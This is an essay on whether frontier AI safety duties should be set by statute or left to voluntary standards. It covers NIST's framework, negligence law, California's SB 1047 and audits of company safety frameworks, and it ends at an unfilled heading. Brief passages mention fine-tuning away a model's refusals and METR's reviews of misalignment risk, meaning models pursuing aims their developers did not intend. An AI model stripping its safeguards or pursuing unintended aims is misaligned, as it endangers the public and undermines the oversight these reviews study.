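# Should frontier AI safety duties be written into statute or left to voluntary standards bodies?

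## Legal duties, voluntary standards and the ways they are combined

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models; laws usually identify them by computing power, cost or revenue. The abilities that make these models useful in programming and biology can also help someone break into a network or make a pathogen. Broadly, a legislature can respond by writing safety duties into statute, so that a public authority or a court can enforce them, or by leaving safety practice to the companies and to standards bodies, the organisations that write technical specifications. The choice became a public dispute in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill, but many proposals combine a legal duty with a standard, and the details of the combination determine who can act against a careless developer, and when.

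### Who writes the rules and who can enforce them

A statute binds everyone it covers, whether or not they agreed to it. It usually also specifies who can enforce it, which may be an agency, a state attorney general, or injured people with a right to sue. Some statutes let the enforcer seek a fine or a court order before any harm occurs.

*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) defines a standard as an agreed-upon way of doing something. Formal bodies write many standards, but others begin inside one company. Adobe, for example, released the PDF format in 1993, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) made it an open standard in 2008. Following a standard like PDF is voluntary unless something else requires it, such as a law, a contract, an insurer's terms or a government purchasing rule.

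The bodies that write AI standards cannot enforce them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, can publish a method for assessing a model, but it cannot fine a developer for ignoring the method. The international bodies ISO and IEC and Europe's CEN and CENELEC cannot fine developers either.

### NIST's framework has no pass mark

The leading American example is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI, from a bank to a model developer. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of that guide, divides the work into four functions:

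- Govern: decide who is responsible for risk, make executives answerable for decisions about it, and settle how much risk the organisation will accept.
- Map: describe what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could hurt, with the likelihood and size of each impact. This should be enough for a first decision on whether to go ahead.
- Measure: test the system before deployment and regularly afterwards, and record the risks that nobody can yet measure.
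- Manage: act on the results, by reducing a risk, accepting it or withdrawing the system, and respond when something fails.

Under one item in "measure", the developer should demonstrate that the system is safe and that its remaining risk does not exceed "the risk tolerance". NIST wrote that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", and that organisations should define a reasonable one themselves where no established guidelines exist. Two companies could therefore run the same tests on the same model, get the same results and make opposite decisions about release, and both would be following the framework. They could also skip some of the listed actions, which NIST wrote "do not constitute a checklist".

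The gap is understandable. NIST acknowledged that experts had not agreed on robust and verifiable ways to measure AI risk, and it is hard to set a limit without an agreed measure. Still, anyone who proposes the framework as an alternative to legislation is proposing a way to organise decisions about risk that leaves the decisions to the company.

### From company promises to licences

The forms of obligation on offer run, roughly, from the least binding to the most.

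A company commitment is a public promise, for instance to test every new model for dangerous abilities, that the company can usually rewrite or drop. It still has some legal effect, because courts admit a firm's internal policies as evidence, and Hurwitz and Lu found that a firm's departure from its own safety practice can count against it when the departure increased the risk. An outside body controls the text of a voluntary standard, so the company cannot soften the wording on its own, though it can still ignore the standard.

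The lightest statutory approach requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which is a written policy for testing for and limiting severe risks. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, takes this approach. The developer chooses much of the framework's content, and the state enforces compliance with it.

A statutory duty of reasonable care goes further, because the developer no longer sets its own test. A court asks what a careful developer would have done in the same situation, and it can use published standards as evidence, but they are not conclusive.

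The European Union's AI Act uses a presumption of conformity. The legislature states a duty in general terms, a standards body writes a detailed way of meeting it, and the authorities presume that anyone who follows the recognised standard complies with the law, unless someone shows otherwise. The standard is voluntary, but a developer who takes a different route has to demonstrate compliance itself. Article 40 offers the presumption to providers of both high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models, though only for the duties that the standard covers. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) explains that the design for high-risk systems comes from product-safety law, and that the Act has the provider put the system through a conformity assessment, declare that it complies and affix the CE mark, rather than relying on a public authority to evaluate and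 authorise each system. This arrangement gives the standards body considerable practical power, and developers cannot use the presumption until the standard exists.

A detailed rule specifies the required action, such as running a particular test, keeping a particular record or reporting within a set number of days. Compliance is easy to check, but the rule can quickly go out of date.

The last approach is licensing, which *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes as requiring a company to seek a regulator's permission before it develops or deploys certain systems. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 works this way for self-driving vehicles, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) compares part of the Act to a driving test. A milder version lets companies release models without seeking permission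 but gives an authority the power to block a release.

The order is approximate, because a vague duty of care with large penalties may change a company's behaviour more than a detailed rule with a small fine.

### Negligence, the duty that needs no new statute

American AI developers already owe a general safety duty under tort law, the mostly judge-made law that lets injured people sue for compensation. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) concludes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Stricter rules for defective products might also apply, but no state's courts have clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service.

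A negligence claim has four elements: the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care; the defendant breached it by failing to take reasonable care; the breach caused the injury; and the injury is of a kind that the law compensates. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) recounts that some scholars use a formula to determine breach, though others dispute the approach. Under the formula, omitting a precaution is negligent when P × L > B, where P is the probability of harm, L is the size of the loss and B is the burden of the precaution.

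A company can be liable for omitting a precaution even if the rest of its industry omits it too. In the classic case, two tugs each lost a coal barge in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so neither crew heard the evening forecast of stronger winds. The owner could argue that it had followed common practice, since only one coastal company supplied its tugs with receivers, but it still lost. Hand (1932) wrote in *The Tj Hooper* that a whole trade may lag behind and that "Courts must in the end say what is required". The detailed statute on ships' radios at the time dealt with transmitters for calling for help, so the owner's liability for the lack of receivers came from the general duty of care.

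In their survey of technology cases, Hurwitz and Lu found that compliance with a standard almost never wins the case for the defendant, and that non-compliance alone is rarely enough to lose it. Their pool of reported decisions is fairly small, but the pattern recurs in fields from railroads to medical devices. They expect AI standards to enter trials mainly through expert witnesses, who will use them to explain what a competent safety process looks like. Legislatures can give standards more weight. Some state statutes presume that a manufacturer who met a recognised standard is not liable. Without such a statute, following NIST's framework would help a developer in court but would not protect it from liability.

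Van der Merwe and colleagues give three reasons why someone might prefer liability to regulation, though they give liability a supporting role beside regulation. Courts can judge precautions that no rule-writer thought of. Companies may find fifty states' courts harder to capture than a single agency. The prospect of damages also gives companies a reason to do more than the regulatory minimum. Ramakrishnan adds that negligence law covers harms that product rules miss, such as those from a stolen model or from one that a company uses only internally.

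One objection to liability is that it is unclear what counts as reasonable care. An essay in Lawfare points out that "reasonable" works well as a test where a community shares norms, but that software developers have never agreed on what reasonable practice is. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, a newsletter essay, raises the same difficulty and warns that liability could halt the software industry's growth. For catastrophes, the larger problem is that compensation comes only after people have died, often years later, and the harm may exceed what the company can pay.

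A hypothetical example shows how the limit on assets weakens the incentive to test. Suppose that testing and the resulting safeguards would cost $2 million and cut the chance of a trillion-dollar pandemic by one in 100,000. The expected saving to society is $10 million, so a court using the formula would find it negligent to omit them. But a developer with $50 billion in assets cannot lose more than that, so its own expected saving is only $500,000, and on purely financial grounds it would skip the test.

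Liability can also discourage a company from looking for danger, because what it finds may become evidence against it. Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying in AI, where society depends on developers to discover the risks. In September 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law should come first, since highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 he had concluded that such capabilities were emerging and that independent parties needed legal power to check developers before harm occurs.

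### One careless release under each form

Suppose a company releases a powerful model without testing whether it can help a novice make a biological weapon, and nobody has misused the model yet.

| Legal form | Has the company broken a rule? | Who can act? | Before harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company commitment | Only its own promise, if it made one | Customers, investors and the press; a consumer-protection agency if the promise misled buyers | Mostly by pressure |
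| Voluntary standard | No | Nobody, unless a contract requires the standard | Only a contract partner |
| Duty to publish a framework and follow it | Yes, if it published none, or if its framework promised the test | The authority that the statute names | Yes |
| Reasonable care | Probably, but a court has to decide | Victims, under ordinary negligence; a public authority too, if a statute says so | Not for damages; otherwise only if a statute grants the power |
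| Presumption of conformity | Probably, if the underlying duty includes assessing this risk; the company cannot rely on the presumption | The regulator | Yes |
| Detailed rule requiring the test | Yes, on the day of release | The regulator | Yes |
| Licence | Yes, if it released without permission | The licensing authority | Yes, before the release itself |

Under a duty to publish and follow a safety framework, a company that promises to test for biological weapons risks and skips the test breaks the law, while a rival whose framework never mentions those risks may comply. The statute can prevent this by saying which risks a framework must cover. A detailed rule requiring the test also avoids the problem, but a company can run the test badly and still formally comply.

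If an attacker does use the model and people die, their families could sue for negligence. Duty should not be hard to show, since everyone owes reasonable care to people whom their activities foreseeably endanger. To show breach, the families would point to competitors that run such tests. They could also cite OpenAI's June 2026 report, which Ramakrishnan discusses, that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. After that report, a developer would struggle to call the danger unforeseeable.

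The claim could fail on causation. The families must show that the attacker used this model, would not have succeeded without it, and would have met effective safeguards if the company had tested it. The company will argue that the attacker's crime breaks the causal chain between its omission and the deaths. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect many courts to reject that defence where misuse was foreseeable, but note that other courts have shielded gun makers from comparable claims, so outcomes may differ between states. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would allow the defence only for sophisticated attempts to get round a model's safeguards, which the attacker here may not have needed.

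### The general case for each side

Supporters of statute make three arguments. The first is that the law can be enforced, whereas a company under commercial pressure can abandon a promise when keeping it becomes expensive. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that third parties are right to distrust companies that check "their own homework". The second argument is that one firm's carelessness weakens its rivals' reasons to be careful, and a common legal duty means that no firm is put at a disadvantage by testing properly. The third is that how much risk of a pandemic the public should bear is a political question. NIST's framework leaves that decision to the company that profits from the release, while a legislature is at least accountable to the people who bear the risk.

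The first argument for standards bodies is their access to expertise. NIST worked on its framework for 18 months and received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations, according to Dark Reading's *NIST Risk Management Framework Aims to Improve Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence*. Few legislatures could match that level of consultation on a technical text, and much of the relevant expertise is inside the companies. Brundage and colleagues distrust companies' checks on themselves, but they also do not want to rely entirely on governments for skill and agility, so they propose private auditors with access to confidential information.

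Standards are also easier to revise than statutes, at least in principle. NIST calls its framework a "living document" and numbers its versions, although the 2023 text remains in place while NIST works on a revision. A developer can also apply one ISO standard in every country where it operates, whereas national and state laws may impose different duties on the same model.

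## California's SB 1047: the bill's text and the letters for and against it

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Senate passed an early version 32 to 1, and both houses passed the final text at the end of August. Most of the letters about the bill address earlier drafts. Wiener later rewrote several provisions that critics had attacked, so some of the best-known objections do not apply to the text that reached the governor.

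### What the final text required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the operation thresholds every year, but it could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which would have risen only with inflation.

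The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included the same toll from a model that committed what would be a serious crime for a human, with little human supervision, and other harms of similar gravity. The main duties followed a model's life:

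- Before training, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a "safety and security protocol", the bill's term for a safety framework. An outsider had to be able to check whether the company had followed the protocol, and the company had to publish a redacted copy.
- Before release, or internal use beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.
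- Every year from 2026, it had to hire an outside auditor. A senior executive also had to sign an annual statement of compliance.
- Within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident, such as the theft of a model, it had to tell the state attorney general.

The attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. If the compute cost $100 million, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million. The $10 million limit is 2% of the $500 million damage threshold for critical harm, but the attorney general could also seek damages.

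These penalties would have applied only if the violation had caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A company that released a model without testing for biological weapons risks would have broken the law on the day of release. The attorney general could have sought a court order against the company, but could not have fined it without showing harm or an imminent threat.

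Section 22606(b) listed what a court should weigh in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how rigorously it investigated risks, and whether its protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers of comparably powerful models. If three companies hired biologists to try to extract weapons advice from their models, while a fourth only gave its model a multiple-choice quiz, the fourth company's protocol would count as evidence against it. Courts could compare the published protocols, so one company's improvement could raise what they expected of the others. If every company did little, the comparison would set a low standard, but a court could still find the whole industry careless, as Hand did with the tug owners, because the bill made all of these considerations "relevant but not conclusive".

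### Would it have covered startups?

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, put this objection first in its letter of 2 August. The firm was answering a letter of 1 July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, in which Wiener (2024) insisted that only large labs would spend $100 million on training a model. Andreessen Horowitz called that threshold "largely meaningless" because many AI startups had raised more than $100 million. But a startup can spend what it raises on salaries, data and many small training runs, and the bill counted only the computing power for a single model.

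The firm counted "at least three existing models" above the threshold and expected the number of covered models to at least triple within the year. It noted that computing power for training was growing 4.1-fold a year, and said it was a "virtual certainty" that the thresholds would soon cover a large number of startups.

The count used the wrong threshold. The three models exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold for fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. A newly trained model had to exceed 10^26 operations for the bill to cover it, and Wiener wrote that no public model had reached that level. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) put the most advanced models at roughly a tenth of that level.

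Training runs growing 4.1-fold a year go from 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 operations in about ten months, so the firm was probably right that covered models were coming soon. But it also relied on Moore's Law, the long-run fall in the cost of computing, which weakens its forecast. As computing gets cheaper, a run of 10^26 operations eventually costs less than $100 million, and the bill stops covering it. The committee saw this as a possible gap in the bill, since only the legislature could lower the dollar figure.

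Counting the current models above 10^26 operations would therefore only partly test the forecast. The test would also require knowing what each run cost and whether a startup paid for it, and no developer had to make that assessment because the bill never took effect. The firm's evidence made it likely that more models would be covered, but it did not show that many startups would be making them.

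The firm also wrongly claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The duties fell on developers, and a company became a developer only by training or fine-tuning above the thresholds. The firm was right that the fine-tuning threshold had no minimum cost, but Wiener added a $10 million minimum later that month.

### Perjury, liability and vague wording

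Y Combinator, a startup incubator, organised a letter that roughly 140 startups signed. The signatories warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse", according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*. At the time, the bill required executives to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so an honest mistake would not count.

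Andreessen Horowitz accepted that this was "generally correct" and made a better argument. It said executives would have to swear to rough estimates, such as the size of the harms a model might cause. Their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, so the state would learn very little from the filings.

Wiener pointed out that victims could already sue developers under tort law. He also claimed that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and "a catastrophe then occurs", but this described his own bill too narrowly. Anthropic (2024), a frontier developer, read the July text as allowing large penalties without any harm, and even the final version required much less than a catastrophe. The firm replied that contracts often block negligence claims for purely financial losses, which is a weak answer for a bill about mass deaths among people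 who have no contract with the developer. Still, the bill's audits, protocols and reports were new obligations on top of tort law.

The complaints about vague wording varied in merit. Y Combinator feared that the definition of AI might cover Google's search algorithm, but the thresholds on computing power and cost made that unlikely. "Reasonable assurance" was a real problem, because the bill's only explanation of the term was that it did not mean certainty. Wiener asked the critics for better wording, and in August he changed the standard to reasonable care.

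The firm also noticed that the bill was not limited to developers doing business in California, although Wiener had said it applied only to them. The final text still had no such limit, which might have helped a constitutional challenge.

### Guidance that did not exist yet

Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, objected in a letter of 7 August that the bill would require companies to "adhere to voluntary guidance" from industry and NIST that had not been written (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She argued that the science of AI safety was too young to support legal duties.

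Earlier versions did contain such a requirement. In April the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) summarised the bill as requiring developers to "implement all covered guidance" unless they could rule out dangerous capabilities in advance. That guidance included NIST's publications, industry best practices and the safety standards of standards bodies. The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) dropped the standards bodies from the definition but kept the duty to implement the rest. Later in June, the Assembly committee's amendments replaced that duty with an instruction to "consider" guidance. Anthropic's letter of 23 July also quotes the word "consider", so Lofgren seems to have been describing a requirement that had already been removed.

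Under section 22603(i) of the final text, developers "shall consider" industry best practices and guidance from NIST, the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and other reputable standard-setting organisations. A developer could consider NIST's advice, take a different approach and still comply. Following the advice also did not create a presumption of compliance, whereas following a recognised standard can do so under the EU's AI Act.

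Lofgren's broader point is stronger. Andreessen Horowitz also complained that AI safety had no standardised metrics, which would make audits difficult for both sides. The final bill told the Government Operations Agency to issue binding rules for auditors, consistent with guidance from NIST and the AI Safety Institute. So although developers only had to consider that guidance, it could have shaped how auditors judged them. But audits were to start in January 2026, and the agency had until January 2027 to issue the rules, so the first auditors might have had only general "best practices" to work from.

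Andreessen Horowitz was wary even of voluntary guidelines. The bill at the time provided for a state committee to write guidelines for open-source developers, and the firm warned that courts and regulators often use such documents to decide what is reasonable. The warning fits what Hurwitz and Lu found about standards in litigation. It also applies to NIST's publications, so leaving safety to voluntary standards would not remove the legal risk that worried the firm.

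### Open models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download and alter the model. Critics said the bill's "kill switch" would make this impossible, because a developer cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. Wiener replied that the shutdown duty applied only to models under the developer's control. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the wording set this limit for modified copies but not for the original model. The Assembly committee's June text supports the firm's reading. The final version resolved the problem by limiting the duty to models "controlled by a developer".

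Responsibility for altered copies was harder to resolve. Lofgren expected large companies to stop releasing open models if they could be liable for what others did with them, and small companies depend on those releases. Midha (2024), a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, compared the bill to holding carmakers liable for crashes in cars that drivers had modified. The comparison appears in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview the firm published.

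Anthropic replied in its letter that a laptop maker cannot realistically stop a terrorist from using its product to plan an attack, but a developer can train a model to refuse to help. With open models, however, a user can also train the refusals away. The Assembly committee doubted that a developer could guarantee its model would stay safe after someone else fine-tuned it with almost a third of the original computing power. Using leaked and possibly unreliable figures, the committee estimated that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens (pieces of text), while fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, or one part in 65 million, could start to change a model's behaviour.

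The August amendments gave developers some protection. A developer was responsible only if its model had caused or "materially enabled" the harm, and information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. Read literally, the final definition also excluded copies fine-tuned for $10 million or less, which would be most altered models. That may have been a drafting error, because the developer's protocol still had to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications.

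Even so, the bill would have been harder on open developers, who cannot monitor users or cut off access after release. A supporter could answer that a developer should not release a model that strangers can cheaply modify to give weapons advice. No public model had reached the threshold in mid-2024, so the burden on open development would have depended on how many future models were that dangerous.

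### Anthropic's proposal and the August amendments

Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener changed its approach to enforcement. The company argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices. Its leaders had spent months on its own framework, and the first product launch under that framework still uncovered many ambiguities. Anthropic also argued that a state agency with no experience building frontier models might require the wrong things.

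Anthropic wanted the state to make developers publish a protocol and be honest about it, but to let them decide its contents. If a catastrophe followed and a poor protocol had contributed to it, the developer would share liability. This approach, which Anthropic called deterrence, does not require the state to know the right precautions in advance. Its weakness is that the harm can far exceed what the developer can pay, as in the earlier pandemic example.

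Wiener accepted many of these suggestions. Calvin explained the changes for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

| Provision | Before the August amendments | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| State oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | The existing Government Operations Agency, under a board |
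| Executive's filing | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance, with no new criminal liability |
| Civil penalties | Possible without harm | Only for harm or an imminent threat |
| State rules for auditors | Non-binding guidance | Binding regulations |
| Safety protocol | Full copy to the state | Redacted copy to the public; full copy to the attorney general on request |

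In one respect, Wiener weakened enforcement more than Anthropic had asked. The company had been willing to let the state enforce the duty to publish and implement a protocol before any harm occurred. Under the final text, a developer that published nothing might have faced a court order, but not a fine until its violation caused harm or an imminent threat.

In a second letter, on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this. The company was still concerned about the binding audit rules and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred.

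### What the other opponents wanted

Andreessen Horowitz did not propose a federal standard, though people often describe this dispute as a choice between state law and federal standards. In its letter, the firm asked in general terms for regulation in line with "expert recommendations and global best practices", and did not offer NIST's work as an alternative. Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer", laws aimed at people who misuse models, and more public investment in security and open-source AI. In its own letter, Y Combinator also put responsibility on those who abuse the tools. Its request for a "balanced approach", which Wiener quotes, did not include a federal rule. Wiener complained that neither organisation had offered a realistic alternative.

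In a letter of 19 August, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, both California Democrats in Congress, welcomed the amendments, especially the public reporting, but still opposed the bill (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They argued that states should defer to Congress on this subject and that federal rules should control the physical tools needed to make weapons. They did not propose a federal safety duty for frontier developers.

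Other large companies opposed the bill. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes Meta's warning that it would "deter AI innovation" and Google's warning that California would become one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024) names OpenAI among the opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress also opposed it. NVCA, which represents the venture capital industry, asked for a focus on specific high-risk uses in its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024).

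Prominent AI researchers disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, endorsed it, while Fortune (2024) reported that Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 but did not argue for leaving safety to the companies. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, called for enforceable consequences for bad actors, and accepted that a California-only law might be justified.

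Newsom objected mainly to the thresholds. He wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could create "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be equally dangerous. Andreessen Horowitz had complained that the same thresholds would cover too many developers. Newsom's criticism fits the text better, because the agency could lower the operation count but not the $100 million minimum. But his criticism is a reason to extend the law to some smaller models, and the veto left the large ones uncovered as well.

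Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. These would be serious flaws in a law about biased hiring software, but the objections are less persuasive against a bill about catastrophic misuse, because a model that can help make a pathogen is dangerous even if most customers use it to write emails.

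Finally, Newsom wanted regulation to rest on evidence, and pointed to the guidance on national security risks that the US AI Safety Institute was preparing. The bill already required developers to consider the institute's guidance, and required the state's own guidance and audit rules to be consistent with it, so he could have signed it and still relied on the institute's work.

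## The record of voluntary commitments and standards bodies

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to sign eight voluntary commitments on testing, security and public reporting, and Apple signed them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses how well the 16 companies kept them. It breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, and scores them using material each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored all the items separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

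The 16 companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero. The average for this commitment is 17% in the paper's abstract but 22.9% in its results section. Only the lower figure is possible, because none of the other five companies scored above 66.7%, so the average cannot exceed 21%.

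These scores all measure public disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it gets zero. Wang and colleagues accept that full disclosure could weaken security. The scoring was generous elsewhere. Watermarking had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models received full marks. The audit also doesn't show whether the promises changed any company's behaviour. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for example, but would probably have advertised them anyway.

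### The Seoul frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a more specific promise to publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not stay below those thresholds (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025).

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that twelve signatories had published frameworks and six others, including the French developer Mistral, had not. They scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%.

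The scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They calculate that a framework combining the best provision from each of the twelve companies would score 54%, which is a better guide to what was feasible. The typical company left out many provisions that a competitor had already written down.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. They mostly described the limit with words that can't be measured, like "severe" or "acceptable". All of them also scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

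Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. They judged only the wording of the frameworks, and a company's conduct can be better or worse than its wording. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), although its framework had promised to share evaluation results. An early draft of that framework had set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack capabilities, and the final version, published in August 2025, no longer contained them.

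In the newest scoring, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received a C+ overall, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Grades for safety frameworks alone ranged from B- to F. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which failed, told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their model weights.

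The grades are therefore open to dispute. The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds. This finding depends much less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can check it against the published frameworks.

### How the promises changed

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks, commitment by commitment. Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to a less prominent document. Google DeepMind's framework, for instance, had set one threshold at the point where AI was "substantially accelerating" research, for example by doubling its 2020–2024 rate. The new version dropped the figure and the dates, and the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

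The 75% figure excludes the 173 new commitments that companies added, so additions and strengthened commitments together slightly outnumbered the weakened ones. However, this count gives a promise to stop training the same weight as a promise to update a web page, and a third of the additions came from one revision by Meta.

Zhu also checked whether each company's own account of a revision told readers what had changed. Companies did not clearly identify 64% of material changes, and did not mention 30% even in general terms. They were more likely to leave out a weakening than a strengthening. Language models did most of the coding and no second person checked it independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The 30% figure is safer because it doesn't depend on the distinction between a clear announcement and a partial one, which is especially debatable.

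Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, is the most important case because it was the template for several others. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, replaced that commitment with measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what others do and a longer list it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduced public safety goals the company calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

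Anthropic (2026) was unusually open about its reasons for the change. It had found that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. A company might also be unable to build some of the strictest safeguards alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who gave a blunter reason, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

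This is what supporters of statute predict. The company rewrote its promise rather than breaking it, and did so before the demanding part applied, partly because of competition. A law covering all the competitors would at least have removed that reason, although it would not have made the tests more conclusive.

Anthropic credits the older policy with the filters against chemical and biological weapons advice that the company activated in May 2025, and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. Legislators later drew on those frameworks. A voluntary promise can therefore work as a trial run for a law, and California probably could not have written SB 53 so quickly if no company had written a framework first.

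### Outside reviewers, by invitation

Version 3.0 also commits Anthropic to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of these reports. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the first report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low.

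METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined the danger that models pursue aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, so the voluntary arrangement did make an unwelcome verdict public.

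According to Akinai (2026), writing for a small Japanese news site, Anthropic began that same month to give six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team had, and kept no veto over their published risk analysis. With extensive access to confidential data, METR then examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

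Outsiders cannot fully check that judgement. METR's longer study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative because, the company said, it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but a law could require the company to show such evidence to a regulator in confidence, whereas METR sees only what the company agrees to show.

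The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that outside checks on whether developers follow their own safety frameworks were still limited, partly because no standardised audit existed.

### OpenAI stopped without an order

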